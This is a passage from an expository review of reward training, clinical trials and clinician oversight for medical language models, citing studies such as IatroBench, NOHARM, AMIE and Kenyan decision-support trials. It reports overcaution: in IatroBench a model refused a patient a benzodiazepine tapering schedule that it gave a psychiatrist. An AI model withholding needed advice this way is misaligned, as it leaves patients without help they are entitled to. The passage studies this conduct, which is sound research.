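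A reward can encourage a model to say what information is missing when it declines to answer. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a mix of questions, about 30% of which had no answer. On those, the model earned 0.3 for abstaining and another 0.7 if a judge agreed that it had named the missing information. On answerable questions, it earned 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know", to discourage needless refusals. For Mrs Novak's question, this reward would favour asking about her other medicines over simply refusing to answer.

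The resulting model was competitive with much larger models on unanswerable questions. But the questions were mainly general, and the reward requires each one to be labeled as answerable or unanswerable. The reward also scores abstaining on an answerable question lower than answering it wrongly, which is the opposite of what one would want for a question about drug doses.

### Withholding advice that a patient needs

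Caution can also do harm. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) collected 3,600 responses from six models to 60 medical scenarios in which a model's safety training is likely to conflict with the advice the patient needs. It scores the harm in what a response says from 0 to 3 and the harm in what it leaves out from 0 to 4.

In one scenario, a patient has taken a high dose of alprazolam, a sedative, for three years. The psychiatrist who prescribed it has retired, the next appointment is six weeks away, the family doctor won't prescribe it, and ten days of pills are left. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures, and the patient asks for a schedule to reduce the dose. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to give one in all five responses, though it warned about stopping suddenly, listed danger signs and suggested ways to get a short-term prescription. When the question about the same case came from a psychiatrist,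 it gave a schedule every time. The average score for harm by omission was 2.0 for responses to the patient and 0.2 for responses to the psychiatrist.

Gringras compared 22 such pairs. Harm by omission was 0.38 points higher for patients than for doctors, averaged over five models. The average excludes a sixth model, GPT-5.2, which often returned no text in the doctor's version. Gringras also checked responses against lists of actions that a good response should include. For actions likely to trigger safety training, such as giving a schedule, the models included 68.9% when answering patients and 82.0% when answering doctors. For other actions, the figures were 71.2% and 72.9%. This suggests that the models could give the advice but selectively withheld it from patients.

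The size of the effect depends on the judge. Claude Opus 4.6 produced the main scores, including those for its own responses. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the average difference was 0.22, and most of that came from Llama 4, which also did badly with doctors. The difference for Claude Opus fell from 0.65 to 0.06. With two other judges, the average difference was small enough to be due to chance.

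Part of the gap comes from different definitions of harm. Gemini gave a score of zero to 86.6% of the responses that Claude Opus marked as harmful by omission. Gemini's rubric allows at most a mild score if the response offers any workable next step, such as going to an emergency department. Two physicians' scores on the same rubric matched Gemini's about as closely as they matched each other's, so a better judge wouldn't close the gap. The reference answer for the alprazolam case is also open to dispute, since according to that answer, ten days is too short for a safe full reduction.

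Gringras suggests that the reward may be responsible, since a model learns to say less if training punishes harmful statements and ignores omissions, but notes that the data do not test this because the models' training rewards are not public. Gringras also predicted in advance that models with more safety training would show larger differences between their answers to patients and to doctors. The five models showed no such pattern (a rank correlation of 0.10), though five are too few to rule it out. The scenarios deliberately provoke the conflict, so the scores don't measure how often models withhold advice in ordinary use.

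The arithmetic of penalties does show how a reward could cause this. The rule that answering pays only above 80% assumes that saying nothing costs nothing. For the patient with ten days of pills, it may cost a lot. If a wrong answer costs 4 points and withholding advice costs 2, answering pays whenever

$$p - 4(1-p) > -2$$

which means above 40%. A reward with one fixed penalty for every question would therefore make a model too cautious in an emergency, or too bold about a question that can wait.

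Gringras suggests changing the reward deliberately and measuring both kinds of harm. The exam experiments by Jha and colleagues come closest to this. Their runs on the smaller model differed only in the reward for "I don't know", and the model went from answering every question to answering none. The model that answered none would have received a perfect score on a test that counted only false statements.

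## Clinical validation, from benchmark scores to patient outcomes

Training can lower a model's error rate on stored X-rays, old records and test questions without making any patient better off. Patients benefit only if clinicians catch the remaining mistakes, act on the rest of the text, and give better care than they would have without it. Researchers have begun to test this in clinics, mostly with systems for which nobody has described any reinforcement learning used in training.

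### What each kind of study can show

A hospital that wants a model to draft reports like Mrs Novak's could run six kinds of study, listed here roughly in order of cost:

| Study | What happens | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | The model works through fixed public cases | How it compares with other models | How it does on this hospital's patients |
| Retrospective test | The model works through the hospital's own past cases | Local accuracy | What clinicians do with its text |
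| Reader study | Clinicians work through stored cases with and without the model | Effects on their speed and accuracy | Behaviour under a real workload |
| Shadow deployment | The model runs on live cases and its output stays hidden | Whether it copes with live data | Whether its output helps anyone |
| Supervised prospective study | Patients or clinicians use it while someone watches | Feasibility and common problems | Rare harms, or how patients would have done without it |
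| Randomised trial | Chance decides who gets it | Whether it changes care or outcomes | Harms too rare for the trial's size |

People often draw conclusions that benchmark studies can't support. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review written for sonographers, gives two examples. Models can find errors that researchers have planted in radiology reports, but this doesn't mean that reports in clinical practice will contain fewer errors. Nearly passing a radiology exam is evidence that a model has knowledge, but not that it is ready to write reports.

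The results of a retrospective test also depend on the standard used to judge whether a report is correct. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, tested five models on past emergency patients who had a chest X-ray and a CT scan on the same day. The same-day CT scan makes it possible to check a report against more than another reading of the X-ray. Selecting these patients also favours sicker people, because doctors don't order a CT scan for everyone who has a chest X-ray.

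### Drafts of radiology reports

In a reader study published in March 2025, five radiologists reported on 758 stored chest X-rays, once from scratch and once by editing drafts. Eun Kyoung Hong of Mass General Brigham led the study, and the drafts came from AIRead, a model made by Soombit.ai, according to AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study*. With the drafts, average reading time fell from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds, and the radiologists found 90.8% of widened mediastinal silhouettes (a broad shadow in the middle of the chest), up from 84.3%. The review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* gives these figures and notes that the corresponding author disclosed an employment relationship with the developer.

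According to Health Imaging's *Generative AI increases efficiency, quality of radiology reports*, the radiologists read the same films twice, first without drafts and then with them. Some of the gain may therefore come from familiarity with the films. Giving half of the radiologists the drafts first would have separated the effect of the drafts from that of familiarity.

Hong's group published a second reader study in September 2025, using a different model and 756 X-rays. Reading time fell by about a quarter from 25.8 seconds, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*. Applied Radiology's *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times* (2025) reports that the radiologists accepted the AI drafts more readily as the study went on. They may have learned to use the drafts well or started checking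 them less carefully.

A group at Northwestern University in Chicago went further and put drafts into routine care. *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Chest Radiograph Interpretation in the Emergency Department* (Huang, Neill and colleagues, 2023) describes an initial retrospective test, in which emergency physicians rated reports on 500 X-rays and found the model's about as accurate as the radiologists'. The group then introduced drafts in a system of 12 hospitals from November 2023 to April 2024. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) compared 11,980 readings that used a draft with 11,980 earlier readings by the same radiologists.

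A report took 159.8 seconds on average with a draft and 189.2 without, a saving of 15.5%. The margin of error on the difference was 21.5 seconds, so the true saving could be between about 8 and 51 seconds. Radiologists who didn't use the drafts got no faster over the same period, so a general speed-up is unlikely to explain the difference. But drafts were optional, and radiologists may have used them more often for easy films.

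Report quality did not measurably change. Colleagues who didn't know which reports had started as drafts rated 800 reports and found no difference in accuracy. Radiologists later added a correction to 17 of the assisted reports and 16 of the earlier ones. Corrections are a weak measure of safety, though, because they record only errors that somebody noticed. If a draft omitted a fracture and the radiologist also missed it, the report would count as correct unless the patient came back.

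The same hospitals ran a shadow deployment for unexpected pneumothorax. A program searched the model's drafts for signs of one and logged alerts that no clinician saw. In 97,651 X-rays it raised 78 alerts, and 56 of those patients had a pneumothorax. The final reports contained 33 cases of the kind the program was meant to catch, and it caught 24 of them (72.7%). Because this figure is based on only 33 patients, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 85%. Some of the final reports may also have started as drafts from the same model, which would make the drafts and reports agree more often than they should.

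Random assignment would answer the objection about easy films. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* describes a step in that direction, a prospective study of chest X-ray drafts that randomly assigned 20 radiologists.

Neither main study documents reward training. Huang and colleagues describe a small model trained on the hospital system's own images and reports. *Diagnostic accuracy and clinical value* (2025), a companion paper to Hong's reader study, describes training on pairs of X-rays and reports from 42 hospitals. Both datasets are the kind used for SFT. The gains in speed are therefore evidence that drafting reports with a model helps, but not that the rewards described earlier do.

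### Conversations before a clinic visit

Google's AMIE takes a patient's history by text chat and then suggests possible diagnoses. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it at a primary care clinic in Boston. Patients with an urgent appointment chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand, and their clinician received the transcript and a summary. One hundred patients completed a chat, and 98 of them kept their appointment.

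A physician watched every chat live, with instructions to stop it for any of four reasons:

- a risk that the patient would harm themselves or someone else
- serious distress caused by the chat
- potential clinical harm
- a request from the patient

After the first ten patients, the team paused recruitment and reviewed all the data before continuing. No supervisor had to stop a chat, but supervisors spoke to patients on three occasions, once to rule out a possible emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE about the date of an operation. None of these counted as a safety stop, but a patient alone at home would not have had this help.

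AMIE's first seven suggestions included the final diagnosis in 88 of the 98 cases, and its top suggestion was right in 55. For 52 patients, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so AMIE was judged against the opinion of a clinician who had usually been able to read its list. Physicians who didn't know the source rated AMIE's and the clinicians' diagnoses about equally, and found the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective. But the clinicians had access to AMIE's suggestions, so nobody knows how they would have done without them. Finding out would require a second group of patients who see a clinician without using AMIE first.

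AMIE ran on Google's general Gemini 2.5 models with detailed instructions and no medical fine-tuning, so the study provides no evidence about medical reward training.

### How many cases it takes to rule out a rare harm

"No safety stops" sounds reassuring, but 98 patients are too few to rule out a fairly common problem. If an event happens in a share $p$ of cases, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. The usual upper limit is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

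$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\text{gives}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 98 patients, the limit is about 3%. A system that gave a supervisor reason to stop one chat in 33 would still have a 5% chance of completing the study without a stop. If the true rate were one in 100, the chance would be 37%.

Excluding a rate above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without a single event. If events do occur, the number grows:

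| Events seen | Cases needed to exclude a rate above 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |

Planning for more than the minimum number of cases is worthwhile, because a good system can fail by bad luck. If its true event rate is 1 in 2,000, half the limit, the chance of seeing no events in 3,000 cases is only 22%.

The formula also holds only if somebody notices every event. If supervisors catch half of them, 3,000 cases with no recorded event rule out only rates above 2 in 1,000. This matters most for omissions, because a supervisor watching a chat can easily spot dangerous advice but may not think of the question that AMIE should have asked.

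### Decision support in Kenya and Nigeria

Researchers have run larger studies, with actual patients, of tools that comment on a clinician's plan. These tools answer the same sort of clinical question a doctor might ask a chatbot, but they don't write the record.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o model, in Penda Health's chain of clinics in Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. AI Consult reads the record as the officer fills it in and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer has to acknowledge a red signal before continuing. Penda gave the tool to a random half of the officers in each clinic. The study covered almost 40,000 visits in early 2025, and physicians who didn't know about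 the tool rated the notes from 5,666 of those visits. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial in the same clinics, this time funded by the Gates Foundation. The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers and phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days. The main endpoint was treatment failure, defined as returning with the same symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level or suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis.

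*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in Kano, Nigeria, in which community health workers wrote a plan for each patient, read a model's comments and revised the plan. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. Academic physicians also rated some of the plans, using only the written notes.

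| Study | Judged from the notes | Judged from the patients |
|---|---|---|
| Korom and colleagues | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors | 3.8% not feeling better, against 4.3% without the tool; may be chance |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Better diagnoses, treatment plans and documentation | Treatment failure in 2.2%, against 2.0% without the tool; may be chance |
| Abaluck and colleagues | Academic physicians preferred the revised plans | Physicians who had seen the patients found little or no improvement |

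Clinicians' notes improved in every study, but no study clearly showed that patients' health improved. One explanation is that the patient measures were too crude to detect a modest benefit. In the first Kenyan study, about 60% of patients didn't answer the follow-up call. Another is that the tools improve clinicians' notes more than the care they give. A tool that reads the record prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, and reviewers who see only the record give credit for the added detail.

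The Nigerian results favour the second explanation, because both kinds of reviewer judged plans for the same patients. Health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients after reading the model's comments, but its recommendations on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move the plan away from the physician's plan as towards it. The comments also led health workers to drop malaria tests that came back negative, but to add tests for anaemia and urinary infections that came back negative too, without detecting significantly more disease.

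GPT-4.1 found 22% fewer treatment errors with the Kenyan tool, while physicians rating the same kind of notes found 13% fewer. Korom and colleagues suggest that the gap could reflect Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less reliable once people work to improve it. Officers had revised their notes until one OpenAI model no longer flagged problems, and another OpenAI model then graded them.

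In the main result of the Kenyan trial, failures were slightly more common with the tool before adjustment, but the odds ratio adjusted for clinic and officer was 0.77, which favours the tool. The direction changed because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At the Pipeline clinic, 585 of the analysed patients saw an officer without the tool and 90 saw one with it, while at Zimmerman the numbers were 401 and 1,088. The adjusted result could still be due to chance, as the plausible range runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool to one more.

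Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from a tool that comments on notes. Their target of 9,000 patients included a 50% increase because patients of the same officer tend to have similar results. Under the same assumptions, detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would take roughly 36,000 patients. Only 31 of the analysed patients died or went into hospital, and by a later calculation, detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients. The team decided not to extend the trial.

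AI Consult is GPT-4o with a long prompt, and the Nigerian tool also relied on a prompt. OpenAI presumably trained GPT-4o on human preferences, as it did InstructGPT, but neither Kenyan paper describes that training.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

Mrs Novak is more likely to ask a chatbot about ibuprofen at home than under a physician's supervision. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of use with 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read a description of a medical problem as if it were their own, chose what to do on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they suspected. The study randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

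The models did well when the researchers gave them the full description, but much of that performance disappeared once a person was involved:

| Stage | A relevant condition came up |
|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full description | 94.9% |
| Model, in conversation with a participant | about 69% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% |

People without a chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people who used one. The groups did about equally well at choosing what to do, but most people in every group chose wrongly.

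In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important details. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, only about a third of them correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the right ones. The models sometimes gave inconsistent advice. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other was told to get emergency care.

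Neither exam questions nor simulated patients would have predicted these results. Scores on exam questions about the same topics were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models. Language models playing patients got better results than the human participants, and the two sets of results were only weakly related. This is a problem for developers who use simulated patients in training, because a model could learn to do well with patients who explain themselves unusually clearly.

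The participants weren't ill, and someone with a real headache might describe it better or take the advice more seriously. The three models are also old now. Newer ones may ask better questions, but only another study with people could establish that. Bean and colleagues tested the models as products and didn't document the rewards used to train them.

### A trial for each task

These results suggest some practical choices for the three tasks. One reasonable set of designs would be:

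| Task | Comparison | Main endpoint | Pause for review if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology report | Radiologists with and without a draft, with chance deciding for each examination | Clinically significant errors in signed reports, checked against the image and any later CT scan | A signed report repeats a critical error from the draft |
| Record summary | Clinicians who edit a draft or write their own summary | Serious errors and omissions in signed summaries, checked against the whole record and with the patient | A patient follows a wrong instruction about a drug or an allergy |
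| Clinical question | Patients who use the chatbot or their usual sources | Whether they seek the right level of care | The model tells someone who needs emergency care to stay at home |

The first two endpoints use the signed text because that is what reaches the patient. Summaries also need checking with the patient, because the record itself can be out of date. Evidence on patient outcomes is especially limited for summaries. Agweyu and colleagues cite a pilot trial in Japan in which notes drafted by a model were judged better than notes clinicians wrote alone, but this result again concerns the quality of documents, not patient outcomes.

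Patient satisfaction would be a poor main endpoint. In the first Kenyan study, some patients were apparently happier with a prescription they didn't need. Of those who received an inappropriate drug, 7.9% later sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate drugs.

Randomising each examination works for draft reports if using them doesn't change how radiologists read other films. Randomising patients would have worked badly for AI Consult because the officers learned from using it, so Agweyu and colleagues randomised the officers instead. The share of these officers' visits that triggered a red alert at the first check fell from 45% to 35% during the study.

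A stopping rule should set in advance how many events will pause the trial. Suppose a hospital will accept one serious uncorrected error per 1,000 summaries and pauses the trial at the second such error in the first 500. The trial then has a 9% chance of pausing unnecessarily if the true rate is 1 in 1,000, and a 96% chance of pausing as it should if the true rate is 1 in 100. A single event clearly caused by the model may justify a pause even if the limit hasn't been reached, and someone independent should decide whether it does. The Kenyan trial had a safety board that reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients, was told of each serious event within 48 hours and could recommend stopping.

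Before a shadow deployment, a hospital should also decide whether anyone will look at the hidden alerts in time to act, even though acting on them weakens the comparison. Korom and colleagues ran AI Consult silently for the officers who didn't have access to it. One of those officers' patients, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, died after the hidden tool had raised several red alerts about the heart and lungs. At Northwestern, an emergency department sent home a patient with a large pneumothorax and called the patient back six hours later.

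### Other hospitals, other patients and new versions

A good result in one place may not carry over to another. The Northwestern model includes the radiologist's name in its input, so another hospital couldn't just install it and expect the same drafts. Penda had to write Kenyan guidelines into the tool's instructions and stop it from asking for tests its clinics don't offer. Penda also found that the tool became too slow when many officers used it at once, which no earlier test had revealed. In the Oxford study, one chatbot told a participant in the UK to call the Australian emergency number. A retrospective test on a few hundred local cases, followed by a shadow deployment, would catch many such problems at little expense.

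Averages can also hide how little evidence there is for some patients. Only 136 of the 9,347 patients in the Kenyan analysis were over 55, and 64 of them saw an officer with the tool. Even if none of the 64 had come to harm, the true rate of harm among older patients could be above 4%. The trial provides almost no reassurance for someone like Mrs Novak, who is 71 and takes warfarin.

The Boston study excluded people who were pregnant, had a mental health complaint, mainly spoke a language other than English or had no computer. Two such patients still entered the study and had to leave partway through a chat, because one wanted to discuss a pregnancy and the other a mental health problem that they hadn't given as the reason for their appointment. In ordinary use, patients like those excluded would also use the system.

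Benefits can be just as uneven. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* describes a study of 18,680 chest X-rays in which detection software saved an average of 1.5 seconds per film. All of the saving came from films on which the software found nothing, so a hospital with sicker patients would save less time.

Finally, a study's results apply to the version of the model it tested. Halfway through the Boston study, the team replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash because the servers were slow. Brodeur and colleagues expected little loss of performance, but they didn't design the study to check. With about 50 chats on each model, the upper limit for the rate of safety stops is nearly 6% for each model alone. Agweyu and colleagues likewise describe their result as a benchmark for its time, since it applies to the May 2025 release of GPT-4o.

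Repeating a trial of 9,000 patients for every update isn't realistic. A hospital could instead keep a fixed set of local cases, including rare and dangerous ones, and compare the old and new versions on it. The new version could then run on live cases without affecting care, followed by a period of supervised use. Changes to the tool's instructions need the same tests, because they can alter its behaviour as much as a new model does. If the tests find a clear difference, the earlier trial is no longer strong evidence that the new version is safe.

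### Testing the training method

None of these clinical studies compares a reward-trained model with the same model before that training. They test whole products, and the base model, instructions, interface and staff training differ from one study to the next. If a reward-trained system did well in a trial, the result would not show whether the reward training had helped. The training might even have made the text worse, as rubric training did in the laboratory comparisons, while a good interface compensated for the worse text.

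A hospital could test the effect of GRPO fairly cheaply in a shadow deployment, by running two versions of the model on the same live X-rays, one saved after SFT and the other after GRPO. Radiologists who didn't know which version wrote each draft would count its invented and missed findings. If 10% of drafts had a serious error after SFT and 8% after GRPO, a study with separate groups of about 3,200 drafts each would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Using the same X-rays for both versions should reduce the number needed, because difficult films affect both equally. It would make sense to randomise radiologists between the two versions and compare their signed reports only if the shadow deployment showed a difference.

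## Clinician review and the errors it misses

Developers of medical language models usually expect a clinician to read each draft, correct it and take responsibility for it. If a doctor checks and signs Mrs Novak's discharge instructions, the argument goes, mistakes in the draft won't reach her. This depends on four premises:

- A reader can see the error in the draft.
- The reviewer has the source and enough time to check it.
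- The reviewer judges the case independently of the draft.
- The reviewer stays just as careful when drafts improve and errors become rare.

Researchers have found that the first three fail in some situations, and they have barely tested the last. Review still catches many errors, but it misses enough that a clinician's signature is weak evidence that a text is safe.

### Errors with no sentence to check

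If the draft tells Mrs Novak that she has no drug allergies, her doctor can check that sentence against the record. But an omission, as Fox and colleagues point out, leaves no text to point at. Every sentence in the draft may be true even if it leaves out her clotting test. The doctor has to remember the test or find it in the record, then decide that it belonged in the instructions.

Looking for omissions is also more work than looking for false statements. A reviewer can check each sentence of the summary for false statements, but has to go through the source to find omissions. In one set of hospital records used in *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the average summary had about 17 sentences and the average source 115. In another set, the averages were about 36 and 359.

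Even so, omissions aren't always harder to catch than false statements. Biro and colleagues asked primary care physicians to edit AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the physicians missed about two thirds of these faulty drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. All but one physician sent at least one reply with an error in it, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Fox and colleagues note that the physicians caught omissions about as often as false statements. But a reply to a patient is short, so a reviewer has much less to search than in the record of a hospital stay.

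### Potential for severe harm in NOHARM

When language models advise clinicians, most of their severe errors are omissions. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark built from 100 questions that Stanford doctors had sent electronically to specialists. For each case, specialists chose ten changes that shouldn't alter the right advice, such as an extra item of medical history, so the current version (2026) has 1,100 tasks.

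The benchmark lists 4,249 actions that a doctor might take, such as ordering a urine test or starting a particular antibiotic. Three physicians rated each action on a scale from 1, meaning that taking it could cause severe harm, to 9, meaning that leaving it out could. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians agree. A judge matches each model's advice to the list, and it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

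Wu and colleagues tested 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Following a system's advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% of cases for the best system and 24.6% for the worst. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The clinical tools had the lowest error rates. Every model did worse when irrelevant details of a case changed.

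Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. Every system had a lower rate than that, but the worst system's rate was only about a third lower.

These figures measure potential harm in selected cases, not injuries to patients. The judge was strict, often counting an action as missing if the advice only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without a prompt. But a doctor who treats the advice as a complete plan gets no warning that something is missing.

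### Physicians working with GPT-5.4

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study with 101 American generalist physicians. Each wrote plans for six cases: two with conventional resources and no AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. The order varied between physicians. The score combined precision and recall, and a severe error counted 24 times as much as a mild one.

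The physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI, but still lower than many AI systems working alone, partly because they made little use of the help. Only 72 of them sent GPT-5.4 any messages, averaging 1.8 per case, and they often left out appropriate actions it had suggested. If they had added all its suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians and GPT-5.4, so the physicians must have contributed good actions that the model had missed.

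This is only indirect evidence about signing off drafts, because the physicians wrote their own plans and decided when to ask for help, whereas a reviewer starts from a finished text. The scoring also favours anyone who writes down every step, so doctors may lose marks for leaving out what seems obvious.

### Time and access to the source

Reviewers miss many errors even when they have time and the source in front of them. In a small randomised study by Bedi and colleagues, three clinicians completed 75 reviews of summaries and highlighted important content that the summaries had left out. Without automated help, they spent 11.4 minutes on each review and found 50.4% of the omissions. The study used GPT-5 to identify the omissions, and clinicians would dispute some of its choices.

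A clinician who spent 11 minutes on every summary would lose much of the time that drafts are meant to save. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that editing an AI draft of a reply to a patient may take longer than writing the reply from scratch. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of the drafts they were offered. The software also wrote drafts for messages that never received a reply, about 80% of the total, which gave the professionals more to read.

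*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites evidence that users defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify.

A radiologist always has the image on screen, so the worry there is that a finished draft makes them look at it less. Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze*, tracked the eyes of eight readers, two of them medical students, as they reported on 35 chest X-rays in three ways:

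| Way of reporting | Seconds per X-ray | Quick eye movements over the X-ray | Agreement with experts (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 88 | 205 | 0.58 |
| Empty template | 37 | 123 | 0.60 |
| Template filled in by an image classifier | 25 | 97 | 0.71 |

Readers looked around the image less than half as much with the prefilled template as with free text. But most of that drop also occurred with the empty template, and the remaining difference could be due to chance, so it is hard to blame the AI's suggestions for less careful reading. Readers were more accurate with the prefilled template, but less accurate than the classifier alone, which scored 0.81. On balance, their changes to its suggestions made the reports less accurate.

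### Experiments with wrong AI output

Researchers can test whether clinicians review AI output independently by giving them output with known errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. One group received error-free suggestions, and the other received suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors. Physicians in the group with flawed suggestions had significantly lower diagnostic scores.

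Imaging studies give a better idea of how large the effect can be. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested categories that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 study, nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. Some marks wrongly pointed to an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery.

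| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly: right suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Scans with false alarms, rated unremarkable: AI hidden | AI shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Most | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both studies, but even the most experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The mammogram figures somewhat overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, because correct suggestions probably raised the scores used for comparison. The aneurysm study avoids this problem, but each of its percentages comes from only 30 readings. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also cites a simulation with 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI advice made them less accurate than they were without AI.

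Doctors can also read an image correctly and still follow a wrong AI estimate. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation, gave radiology residents wrong estimates of breast cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases they classified correctly, they still changed the patient's management to fit the estimate. A review step that checks only whether the findings are right would miss these errors.

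AI output can make doctors more confident without making them look at the image again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, some residents kept their reading of a mammogram but changed how sure they were of it, mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

### When drafts improve and reviewers relax

Fewer errors in the drafts don't guarantee fewer errors in the signed texts. Suppose 5% of a hospital's drafts contain an error and reviewers catch 80% of them, so 1% of signed texts contain an error. The hospital then installs a better model, and only 2.5% of drafts contain an error. Reviewers now see so few mistakes that they check less carefully and catch only 50%. The share of signed texts with an error rises to 1.25%. For every 10,000 drafts:

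| | Drafts with an error | Corrected | Signed with the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, 80% caught | 500 | 400 | 100 |
| Better model, 50% caught | 250 | 125 | 125 |

If a share $e$ of drafts contains an error and reviewers catch a share $c$ of those, then $e(1-c)$ of all drafts pass review with the error still in them. With the better model, reviewers have to catch at least 60% of the drafts with errors for patients to be no worse off than before.

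Clinicians now correct 125 drafts, down from 400, and the hospital could easily mistake this for a large improvement if nobody checks the signed texts. But dropping review because the model is now good would let all 250 errors through.

Nobody knows how realistic the fall from 80% to 50% is. Wu and colleagues warn that more accurate systems may make the remaining errors harder to catch, but didn't test this. In Hong's second reader study, radiologists accepted drafts more readily over time, but not necessarily because they checked less. In the mammogram experiment, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate. A direct test would be to give similar reviewers drafts with different error rates and measure the share of errors they catch.

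### What review still achieves

Without a draft to review, a clinician usually writes the text alone, and those texts contain errors too. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), radiologists found at least one omission in 12.7% of AI reports and in 8.0% of reports by other radiologists. A reviewer who fixed 37% of the faulty AI reports, and added no new omissions, would lower the AI rate to the radiologists' rate. Reviewers in several of the studies above caught about that share of errors or more.

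Clinicians also often do better with AI assistance than without it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, first alone and then after seeing an AI answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. Thirty-seven physicians improved and one got worse.

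*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which AI help turned pathologists' correct readings into incorrect ones in 0.6% of observations and improved readings more often.

Whether AI feedback improves average accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study of X-ray interpretation, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, the AI would raise average accuracy whenever it was right more than 26% of the time. For students, who gained 13.0 points when it was right and lost 9.6 when it was wrong, the threshold would be 42%. Most products would exceed both thresholds. But an average counts all errors equally, and a few dangerous errors can outweigh many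 small improvements.

### Five ways to strengthen review

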